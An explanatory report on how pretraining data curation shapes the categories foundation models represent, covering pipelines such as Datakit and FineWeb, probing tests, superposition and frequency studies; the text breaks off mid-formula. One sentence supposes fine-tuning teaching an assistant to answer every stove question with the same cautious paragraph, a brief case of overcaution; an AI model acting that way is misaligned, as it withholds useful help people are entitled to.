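# How pretraining data curation shapes the categories foundation models use

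## What curation is, and what it means for a model to use a category

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Some foundation models process text and run chatbots, while others process images for search tools, robots and medical software. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from raw text or images without instruction in any particular task. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) defines post-training broadly, as everything developers do to a model after the initial training on the pretraining corpus. Hall (2026) describes the difference in data in *There is no posttraining data commons*: "Pretraining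 consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks."

Developers rarely pretrain on raw data. They drop items that look useless or harmful, remove duplicates, select material that resembles something they already value, and set how often each kind of item appears. Together, these choices make up data curation. Because curation determines what a model trains on and how often, it may influence which things the model treats as alike.

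An image model might distinguish whippets from Italian greyhounds but treat gas and electric stoves as the same thing. The raw pool of images may have contained many dogs and few stoves, or it may have contained plenty of stoves that a filter removed. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what curation pipelines do and exactly what it means for a model to distinguish two categories or treat them as one.

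### The raw pools

For text, the main public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007 and now holds more than 300 billion of them. A single crawl in October 2026 collected 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came from Common Crawl, and Hall reports that open models still take the vast majority of their pretraining data from such public archives. The largest companies seem to have switched to their own crawlers. Outsiders can therefore study curation closely only where developers publish it, mostly in open models.

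Image models draw on web crawls or social media. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that learns from images without captions or labels. Its raw pool was about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. Users had chosen what to post, and presumably they post more pictures of their dogs than of their stoves. Instagram's content moderation had then filtered the posts before the researchers made any choices.

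### One pipeline from start to finish

*OLMo (2024)*, the report on an open language model, gives a typical order of steps for curating text: language filtering, quality filtering, content filtering, deduplication, source mixing, and tokenization. Other projects reorder or replace some of these steps. Datakit, the pipeline of the Marin project, which builds language models in public, is a recent and unusually well documented example. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Datakit prepared the data for a large training run.

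Datakit starts from 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of that volume comes from a few organisations, including NVIDIA, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, which built their datasets from public crawls and archives, so a good deal of curation happens before Datakit begins. Marin selects further, admitting only datasets with broadly permissive licences or explicit permission for model training.

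Datakit then deduplicates across the whole collection rather than within each dataset, because many open datasets derive from the same crawls. This removes 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8% of the total.

The pipeline then removes benchmark answers. A benchmark is a fixed test with known answers, and a model trained on those answers can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. Datakit flags documents by matching exact 13-word runs against benchmark text and deletes every document it flags, which removes 13.66 billion tokens, or roughly 0.05% of the data. Marin had learned the need for this late in the training of an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, when it discovered that a bundle of its data contained material from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

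The remaining documents go into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. The tools that Marin (2026) published for its August 2026 data mix show that the topics come from clustering documents by their Harrier embeddings, not from an editor reading the web. Harrier is one of the text-embedding models that Microsoft (2026) built for search and for AI agents' memory. It turns each document into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar documents getting similar lists. K-means clustering had already placed 5,000 centres among these lists. Each document joins its nearest centre, and a lookup table merges the 5,000 groups into 40. Another small model uses the text and the Harrier numbers to give each document a single quality score. Marin sets the thresholds between quality bands separately for code, prose and mathematics.

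These buckets are the curators' groupings, and the finished model may not share them. They do limit how the curators can adjust its training data, because the buckets depend on the similarities Harrier has learned. If Harrier places pages about stoves among pages about kitchen furniture, Datakit can only raise or lower the two together within a quality band.

The last step sets the sampling weights, which determine how often training draws from each bucket. Marin trained just over 1,000 small models, called proxy runs, each on a different mixture of the 200 buckets, and measured how well they did on benchmarks. It then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the benchmark result from the weights, and used it to guide the final mixture. This step can change the data far more than the deletions did. A bucket with a weight near zero almost disappears from training, while documents in a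 heavily weighted bucket are repeated many times. The mixture can also change during training. Marin's largest model, with 535 billion parameters, finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, and the training record in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) shows an update to the data mix and a later second phase of it.

It is uncertain how far small training runs can guide a large one. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of DCLM, an open corpus filtered from Common Crawl: the original and one with stricter deduplication. The original produced the better model at one ordinary learning rate (the size of the adjustments made to a model during training), but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

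Wang and colleagues explain this by looking at how a single training step changes the model's error on test data. One part of the change is proportional to the learning rate and depends on how closely the update from the training data matches the direction that would reduce test error. Another part grows with the square of the learning rate and depends on how sharply the error curves. At ordinary learning rates, this second part can be large enough to reverse a ranking of data recipes, so they recommend very small learning rates for proxy runs. Across 23 data recipes, rankings from such runs had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those from a tuned one-billion-parameter model. It is unclear whether this remedy would carry over to a pipeline like Datakit, because they compared whole recipes rather than weights on 200 buckets, and one billion parameters is small by current standards.

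Other developers divide the web differently. *Olmo 3 (2025)* reports dividing an 8-trillion-token pool into 480 subsets, using 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. Topic and quality are related in practice. *Organize the Web (2025)*, which supplied the topic scheme for Olmo 3, examines how filters that aim only at quality also change the mixture of topics. If pages about stoves tend to be badly written shop listings, a curator who filters for quality may unintentionally reduce their number.

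A newer approach replaces the separate rules and classifiers with a language model. Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, gives the model a written description of useful training data and has it turn each raw web page into clean text or discard the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the DCLM method, and models trained on the result predicted text better. Running a language model over the whole web is too expensive, so Liang trained a chain of small, fast models to imitate it, and they agree with the original on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard. People can read the curators' standard in the written description, whereas a conventional quality classifier encodes its standard in numerical weights.

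### Three senses of having a category

In this report, a category is a group of inputs that a model represents as alike, can distinguish from other inputs, or treats alike in its behaviour. A model can have a category in one of these senses but not in another.

All three start from the embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input. The largest DINOv3 model uses 4,096 numbers for an image. A language model produces a separate embedding for each token at each layer, so researchers have to choose which tokens and layers to study. An embedding can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

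A model can have the category "gas stove" in three senses. The first is nearness, which means that its embeddings of gas stoves lie closer to one another than to its embeddings of anything else. The second is readability, which means that a simple formula can pick out the gas stoves from the embeddings, whether or not they form a tight group. The third is use, which means that the model's output depends on the category. For example, an assistant uses the distinction between gas and electric stoves if it warns about gas leaks when a photograph of a kitchen shows a gas stove, but not when it shows an electric one.

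A category can be readable from a model's representations even if the model doesn't group examples by it or use it. Suppose a model represents each photograph of a stove by two numbers. The first runs from 0 to 10 and increases with the brightness of the kitchen. The second is +0.1 for a gas stove and −0.1 for an electric one. A gas stove in a bright kitchen is at (9, +0.1). An electric stove in an equally bright kitchen is 0.2 away from it, at (9, −0.1), while another gas stove in a dark kitchen is 8 away, at (1, +0.1). Judged by distance, this model groups stoves by lighting and has no category of gas stoves. The second number still separates gas from electric without error, so the category is readable, but the model may not use that number in anything it does later.

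### What the tests can show

Researchers check nearness with a nearest-neighbour (k-NN) test. They embed a set of labelled images and a new image, then predict the new image's label by a vote among the k labelled images closest to it. The test requires no further training, so success reflects the layout of the embedding space itself. But if every whippet in the collection stands on a racetrack, the images may be close together because of the track rather than the dog. Failure is only weak evidence that a model lacks information about a category, since the toy model fails on stoves despite having all the information it needs.

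For readability the usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a frozen model's embeddings. "Frozen" means that the model itself no longer changes. The probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the numbers in the embedding, and the researcher fits the w's and b to labelled examples. With two categories, the sign of the score determines the prediction. With more, each category has its own weights, and the prediction is the category with the highest score. In the toy case, a weight of 0 on brightness and 1 on the second number separates the categories.

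In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can split up to 4,097 points in any way, even by random labels, unless the points have some special alignment. High accuracy on the images used to fit a probe therefore proves little, so researchers test it on other images. Even then, high accuracy shows only that the embedding carries information correlated with the label. That information could again be about the racetrack, and the model may never use it.

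In DINOv3, the two tests disagreed about whether balancing the training data helped. Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on the raw Instagram pool and another on a version balanced by clustering similar images and sampling more evenly across the clusters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, balancing lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 80.1% to 79.4% but raised linear-probe accuracy from 84.8% to 85.4%. Both differences are under a point and come from one model per dataset, so they could be noise.

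Neither test shows whether the model uses the category. To test that, researchers change something and check whether the output changes. The simplest method is to change the input, for example by replacing the gas stove in a photograph with an electric one and keeping the rest of the kitchen the same. If the answer changes, the model's behaviour depends on the difference between the stoves, but the experiment doesn't show where inside the model that happens. A causal edit changes the model's internal computation instead. The researcher takes the embedding partway through the computation, alters the part that distinguishes gas from electric (in the toy case, by setting the second number to zero or flipping its sign), and lets the computation continue. If the warning about gas leaks disappears while the description of the rest of the kitchen stays the same, the warning depended on that part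 of the embedding.

Causal edits also have limits. An edit can create an embedding that no real photograph would produce, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to stoves. If the output doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. The method also requires some behaviour to observe, and a model such as DINOv3 outputs only embeddings until someone builds another system on top of it. Most importantly for the study of curation, editing a finished model cannot be used to identify which training data gave it the category. Identifying that data requires at least two training runs that differ in their data.

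### Why a benchmark score is indirect evidence

Most studies of curation report benchmark scores and run none of these tests on particular categories. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every pairing of model design and public corpus from 2019 to 2025. At their largest training budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This suggests that data matters a great deal, at least at small scale. But they measured success on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and a model could gain or lose the distinction between gas and electric stoves without its score changing.

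Part of the problem is that an average score can hide which categories improved. Siméoni and colleagues also tried data built by retrieval, which picks the images from the raw pool that most resemble a chosen reference set. Compared with raw data, retrieval raised accuracy from 70.1% to 86.0% on iNaturalist, a test of telling species apart, but only from 70.3% to 70.7% on ObjectNet, a test of recognising everyday objects. The average of the two rose by about eight points, but almost all of that gain came from plants and animals. This is similar to the model that separates dog breeds finely but groups all stoves together.

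A benchmark can also measure only the distinctions that its labels make. ImageNet's thousand classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog and one class called "stove", so a model's score doesn't depend on whether it can tell gas stoves from electric ones.

Benchmark evidence can also be circular. Datakit's regression sets the sampling weights to raise benchmark results, so a good result on the same benchmarks partly reflects the choice of target. Nguyen (2026), in *Data as Foundation*, found that increasingly aggressive filters tend to overfit to existing benchmarks and systematically exclude valuable data, such as content in languages other than English. Leaked answers make benchmark results even less reliable, and filtering may add to the problem. In a 2026 paper featured by Common Crawl, Nathan Godey and colleagues found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination.

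### Changes in data, representation and behaviour

Suppose a filter removes nine in ten of the stove photographs from a pool. Anyone with access to the pool before and after filtering can confirm this change in the data by counting. The count doesn't show whether the next model's embeddings of stoves will become less distinct, because the remaining tenth may be enough, depending on how often a thing must appear before a model represents it clearly. To find out, someone has to train a model on each version of the pool, keep everything else the same, and run nearest-neighbour tests or probes on both models. Whether an assistant built on the new model gives worse advice about stoves can only be determined by examining the assistant's outputs.

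Studies tend to cover only part of the path from data to representation to behaviour. The DINOv3 comparison changed the data and measured the embeddings, but didn't test how the change affected the behaviour of any finished product. Marin's thousand proxy runs changed the data and measured benchmark results, which are a kind of behaviour, but didn't examine the representations. The unmeasured step can't safely be assumed, because post-training alone can make a model's behaviour differ from what its representations suggest. For example, fine-tuning can teach an assistant to answer every question about stoves with the same cautious paragraph, while a probe on its embeddings still separates gas from electric.

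## How often something must appear before the model represents it clearly

If a filter keeps only a tenth of the stove photographs, whether the next model still represents stoves clearly depends on how training divides a limited number of dimensions among everything in the data. Researchers have developed a theory of this division using very small networks. The evidence from real models is mostly correlations between how often something appears in the data and how well the trained model handles it.

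### Why rare things share space

An embedding has at most a few thousand numbers, but a useful model has to distinguish far more things than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can do this. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a text, and they treat each feature as a direction in the embedding space. Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap.

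Their toy network receives n numbers, one for each feature, most of which are zero at any moment. It compresses them into a smaller number m and then tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. The network represents the feature if the length of Wᵢ is close to 1, and doesn't if it is close to 0. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

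Suppose only feature j is present, with the value 1. The output for another feature i should be zero, but it is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ), so if the two features' directions overlap, the model can output a small positive value for feature i. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If the directions point away from each other, their product is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bᵢ removes small positive products too. Interference is a problem mainly when several overlapping features appear at once, which seldom happens if all of them are rare.

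In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When every feature was always present, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

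Making every feature rarer therefore let the network represent more of them. But curation usually makes some things rarer than others, and that had a different effect. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, and varied the frequency of one. The other four features' directions moved away from that feature's direction as it became more common and closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon formed by the five directions collapsed. The four common features then formed two opposite pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare one.

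When two features always appear together and the network has room for only one of them, it represents their sum and loses the difference between them. Similarly, if a filter removed every photograph of a whippet except those taken at racetracks, an image model might represent "whippet on a racetrack" and have no separate direction for the dog.

The toy network doesn't show whether a large model drops its rare features or represents them with overlapping directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied a similar network with up to 10,240 features, whose frequencies fell off steeply, much as word frequencies do. Under weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features. Under strong superposition, it represented all of them, with nearly perpendicular directions for the frequent features and more overlap among the rare ones. Liu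 and colleagues could switch the network between these regimes by changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the model's weights, while keeping the data the same, so frequency alone doesn't determine what happens to a rare feature.

Measurements of four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) showed strong superposition in all of them. The typical overlap between two directions was about 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, or 1/64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. This suggests that language models more often represent rare things unclearly than fail to represent them at all. However, the measurements cover only the output directions for single tokens, and a category such as "gas stove" may not behave like a token.

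### Counting facts in a language model's training data

Connecting this theory to curation requires counting what a real model saw in pretraining and then examining its internals. Merullo, Smith and colleagues did this for facts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They began with 25 factual relations, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. They dropped one relation, the continent of a landmark, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. The facts involved 10,488 different subjects and objects, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet".

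Merullo and colleagues studied OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. All three have public training data. For the OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches and counted every time a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence, across about two trillion tokens. They did this for eight checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training), so they knew how often each pair had appeared by each checkpoint. For GPT-J, they had to use counts over whole documents.

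The representation they looked for is a linear relational embedding. When a language model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns an embedding of the subject, s, into an embedding of the answer, o. Many layers of nonlinear computation lie between the two. For some relations, however, a single simple formula comes close to the whole computation for nearly every subject:

o = Ws + b

If the same W and b work for Miles Davis, Cat Stevens and almost every other musician, the model handles "instrument played by a musician" uniformly rather than as unrelated facts.

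Merullo and colleagues estimated W from the model itself. Write F(s, c) for the model's computation, where c is the surrounding prompt. Near one example subject sᵢ, calculus gives the approximation

F(s, c) ≈ F(sᵢ, c) + J(s − sᵢ)

where J, the Jacobian, records how much each number in the answer's embedding changes when each number in the subject's embedding changes slightly. They computed J for eight examples of a relation and took the average as W. The average of F(sᵢ, c) − Jsᵢ gave b. Because this method underestimates how strongly the answer responds to the subject, they also scaled W by a factor chosen for each relation.

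A formula could match the model's outputs without reflecting how the model works, especially early in training, when a model tends to give the same answer to everything. The researchers' main measure, the causality score, guards against this. They use an approximate inverse of W to calculate what change to the embedding of Miles Davis should make the model output "guitar", then make that change. The score is the share of such edits that succeed.

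The causality score of a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. The average score exceeded 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues consider nearly perfectly linear, when the average count was above roughly 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The threshold was highest for the smallest model, but three models are too few to establish a rule about size.

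The timing of the co-occurrences during training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, were very likely to have a good linear representation by then. The count is therefore less likely to be just a proxy for how long the model had trained.

Given five worked examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, although stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data. Its causality score on that relation was only 44%, so the model evidently had most of the facts, but not in a form that one linear formula could capture. Filtering the data could therefore disrupt how a model represents a subject even if the model still answers factual questions well.

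The link between representation and frequency is strong enough that a term's frequency in the training data can be roughly estimated from how the model represents it. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression on OLMo-7B that predicts how often a term appeared in training from measurements of linearity, then applied it to GPT-J. For the objects of relations, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, against 42% for a regression that used only the model's confidence and accuracy. Some estimates were much further off, such as 974,550 appearances for the constellation Boötes, which actually appeared 2,817 times. Auditors could use this method to get a rough idea of what an undisclosed training set contains, but not a reliable inventory.

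This evidence is correlational, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim. Because of the cost, they did not train a second model on altered data. Frequent relations may also appear in plainer sentences, or in tables that put each country beside its currency, and either could make them easier to represent. The study also covers facts, not social or visual categories. The researchers set aside associations such as that between pilots and men, since "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". When they tried eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation fell to 0.42, possibly because co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often a text conveys such relations. An experiment on toxic language did alter the pretraining data, by varying the amount of text from the forum 4chan.

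### What a filter could do to a relation

Suppose the subjects and objects of some relation appear together 5,000 times on average in OLMo-7B's raw data. A quality filter that keeps 10% of the documents containing them would lower the average to 500, below the threshold of 1,000, and the relation might lose its linear representation. A filter that keeps 40% would leave 2,000 co-occurrences, which is still above the threshold. To keep the average at 1,000 or more, the filter would have to keep at least 20% of these documents.

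Even the milder filter would take the relation below OLMo-1B's threshold of 4,000. The same data recipe could therefore preserve a relation's linear representation in a large model but make one less likely in a small model. Some relations in the study were represented linearly even though they fell below the threshold.

An average can also mislead, because a few famous pairs may raise a relation's average to 5,000 while most of its pairs appear only a handful of times. Two filters that each keep 40% of the data could then have very different effects if one thins all the pairs evenly and the other deletes the obscure ones.

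The example also assumes that the filter changes nothing else. In practice, developers train for a fixed number of tokens, so they fill the gap with other documents or repeat the ones they kept. If a filter keeps 10% of everything and the developers train on the kept documents ten times, the count is back at 5,000, but the model sees a tenth as many different sentences.

### Frequency relative to everything else

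Controlled experiments suggest that the share of the training data a topic makes up matters separately from how many times it appears. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) created biographies of fictional people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies with web text in different proportions, pretrained models on the mixtures and tested how many of the facts each model could complete.

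Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on data that included 320,000 biographies. The model learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share passed 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share and 80% accuracy at a 40% share. Even when they trained the small model for 16 times as long at a 20% share, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, its accuracy stayed near zero.

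They attribute this to limited capacity. A model that minimises its average error can use capacity to store a fact, which helps more if the fact comes up often, or to predict web text better. When facts make up less than a certain share of the training data, nearly all of the capacity is better used on web text, however long training lasts. A larger model has already made the easy improvements on web text, so extra capacity reduces its error less there, and rarer facts become worth storing. This would explain a threshold that falls as models grow, as it seemed to in Merullo and colleagues' three models.

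Deleting some of the material on a subject can increase what a model learns about it. When Gu and colleagues randomly removed some of the biographies but kept biographies' total share of the training data the same, each remaining person appeared more often, and the models memorised significantly more people. Similarly, a filter that drops half the pages about stoves but keeps their total share constant might improve the model's knowledge of the stoves described in the remaining pages.

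The experiment measured memorised facts in neat artificial sentences, and the shares it tested were far larger than any single subject's share of a real corpus, so the numbers won't transfer. The discontinuity may matter more, because if small models learn nothing from material that larger ones would absorb, proxy runs like Marin's could mislead a curator into thinking the material is useless.

### Images and the logarithm of frequency

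For images, most of the evidence comes from CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned photographs, so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify a new photograph, it embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a whippet" for each candidate class and picks the class whose phrase is closest to the photograph. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the classes, although its pretraining data may well include thousands of photographs of whippets.

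In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined how much a model's performance on a concept depends on how often that concept appears in pretraining data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and estimated how often each appears in five pretraining datasets. For their main counts, a concept had to appear in both the caption and the picture, and an automatic tagging model checked the pictures. They compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

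Performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of points. Steady improvement therefore requires exponentially more data. The table gives average classification accuracy in per cent for one architecture (ViT-B-16) trained on three datasets of about 3 million, 12 million and 400 million captioned images.

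| Matching images of the concept | CC-3M | CC-12M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 16.5 | 51.8 |
| 1–10 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 52.1 |
| 10–100 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 61.3 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2 | 57.1 | 70.7 |

Unlike the facts in the language models, these concepts show no threshold. Suppose a filter cuts a concept from 5,000 images to 500. If the pattern across concepts also held for a single concept as it became rarer, accuracy would fall by about 11 points in the CC-12M model and nine in the LAION-400M model. If the filter kept 2,000 images instead, accuracy would fall by only about four points in either model. A small loss could easily go unnoticed.

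In the first row, the LAION-400M model was right more than half the time on concepts for which the count found no matching images. Some of those concepts must be in the data, since the counting method misses many examples. The model may also draw on what it learned from related concepts. Accuracy depends less on frequency with the largest dataset, and is much higher on rare concepts than with the small ones.

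Udandarao and colleagues checked whether frequent concepts do well only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. They examined a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test data. Its accuracy dropped substantially, but the trend remained. They also tested a model trained entirely on synthetic images and captions, with a different distribution of concepts, and found the same trend.

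The researchers also found that the datasets had similar concept frequencies, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although their makers had collected and cleaned them in quite different ways. The curation evidently left much of the web's imbalance in place. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the data. When the researchers collected new test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, the LAION-400M model in the table scored 39%, compared with 67% on ImageNet.

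A concept's frequency is correlated with its other properties, so changing the data gives better evidence than counting how often the concept appears. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes one such change, a form of balanced sampling that shows a CLIP-type model rare concepts from LAION-400M more often. With half as many training samples as a standard recipe, the model did better on rare ImageNet classes and almost as well on common ones. It still did worse on some frequent classes than the straight line predicts. Udandarao and colleagues had noticed similar dips and attributed them partly to words with several meanings, like "watch" and "bridge".

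### How well CLIP tolerates imbalance

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ordinary supervised classifiers, which learn from images with fixed class labels. It found that CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet class depended much less on how common the class was, and that this dependence weakened further as the training data grew.

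CLIP is less biased towards common classes than a supervised classifier partly because of how it trains. A supervised classifier with a thousand classes compares every image with all thousand, so the common classes always compete with the rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch. In one dataset used by Wen and colleagues, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained around 600 classes, and a batch of web data covers a far smaller fraction of the concepts in the full dataset. To test this explanation, they trained supervised classifiers that considered only a random subset of classes at each step. The classifiers' bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions.

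These findings conflict less with the logarithmic trend than they seem to. Udandarao and colleagues averaged many concepts of similar frequency before drawing their trend lines, which hides how much individual concepts vary. Wen and colleagues computed correlations across individual classes, so their results include that variation. Frequency can therefore shift the average considerably while poorly predicting the result for any one class.

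CLIP's tolerance for rare classes has limits. When Wen and colleagues cut some classes to a single image, or none, in a dataset of about 450,000 images, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on those classes. It recovered when they gave it a text encoder already trained on much more data. Image-only training seems more sensitive to imbalanced data. DINO, an ancestor of DINOv3, did worse on 11 of 12 tests after training on unbalanced web images than after training on ImageNet. Curators therefore have more reason to worry about rare categories when they filter data for an image-only model than when they filter for CLIP.

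Wen and colleagues also found that in CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million images, the failing classes were hard to tell from most other classes. In models trained on 400 million or more, the failing classes overlapped only with their closest neighbours. A model trained on the larger datasets would thus be unlikely to confuse a stove with a dog but might still confuse a gas stove with an electric one. More data may not fix every such case, because some ImageNet labels, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", hardly differ.

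### Things that appear together

A count for each concept ignores the company it keeps. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that two words share a caption, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities. The PMI is positive if the words appear together more often than they would by chance and negative if they appear together less often. Dividing by the separate probabilities corrects for how common each word is.

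Qu and Xie tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M with 200,000 generated images, each pairing an ImageNet object with something else. Accuracy rose with the pair's pointwise mutual information (r = 0.97), which measures how much more often two things appear together than chance would predict. Accuracy was 14 points lower on the least familiar 5% of pairings than on the most familiar 5%. The largest model they tried narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. They also pasted a small picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliar pairings again lowered accuracy, with a gap of about ten points, although the pasted picture was at most a tenth of the size of the photograph. A filter that removes indoor photographs could therefore weaken a model's recognition of whippets in living rooms, even if the total number of whippets in the data stayed the same.

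In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images whose full combination of objects never occurs in a model's training data. CLIP matched captions to these images nearly as well as to familiar ones. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted its success. For an object with a million examples and another with 100, that mean is only 10,000, so the rarer object lowers the predicted success for the pair. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that curators should balance how often individual objects occur.

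Wiedemer and colleagues counted a success if the right match was among the model's top ten, whereas Qu and Xie required the exact class while another object competed for the label. In Wiedemer and colleagues' scenes with three or more objects, some pairs of objects may also have appeared together in the training data. CLIP probably can combine objects it learned separately but does so less reliably when the task requires a fine distinction.

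Very little of this work deals with social categories. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) comes closest. It compares how often emotion words occur in English and Chinese with how accurately Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognise those emotions. In both languages, the models were less accurate on emotions with rarer names, such as "contempt" and "helplessness". But the word frequencies are for the languages in general, not the models' training data. Contempt may also be harder to see than joy, and people may write about it less for that reason.

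## Filtering web text for quality

Filters remove most web text before a language model trains on it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the DCLM corpus, began with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept 3.8 trillion, about 1.6%. Filters remove far more of some subjects and kinds of writing than of others. This changes the mixture and can push a category below the frequency a model needs to represent it clearly.

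### From web page to training text

FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from the company Hugging Face, is a convenient example because its makers tested most steps by training models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes extracting the main text from each page's HTML, leaving out menus and other boilerplate, and then dropping pages from adult websites on a blocklist.

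The next step is language identification. A small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be English, and the pipeline keeps pages that score at least 0.65. Pages in an unfamiliar variety of English can fail this test.

A set of rules then removes pages that don't look like ordinary prose. The rules check each page for word count, repetition, and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). A price list may fail because it has almost no stop words. About 36 trillion tokens remain after these steps, before deduplication.

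FineWeb also borrows rules from C4, an earlier corpus that Google built from a single 2019 crawl. These rules drop lines that mention JavaScript or cookie policies, and whole pages that are very short or contain a curly bracket. The curly bracket rule removes much of the code on the web, because curly brackets usually come from program code. Penedo and colleagues warn that FineWeb probably contains little code as a result. They left out C4's rule that every line must end in a punctuation mark, because it alone would have removed about 30% of the tokens.

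To find further rules, they measured more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, on a better and a worse version of one old crawl. They looked for values that were more common in the worse version, then tested 16 candidate rules by training a model on the text each one kept. The three rules they chose drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one point. The rule on short lines can easily remove poems and recipes.

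Rules like these can remove most of a raw pool before any classifier labels pages by topic. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a similar set of rules, modelled on those used for the RefinedWeb corpus, left 13% of the tokens.

### How a classifier scores a page

The last filter is usually a quality classifier, a small model that learns to tell a reference set of good text from a random sample of the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the standard method. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a document's embedding, as a linear probe does, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, the score for a document x is

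s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

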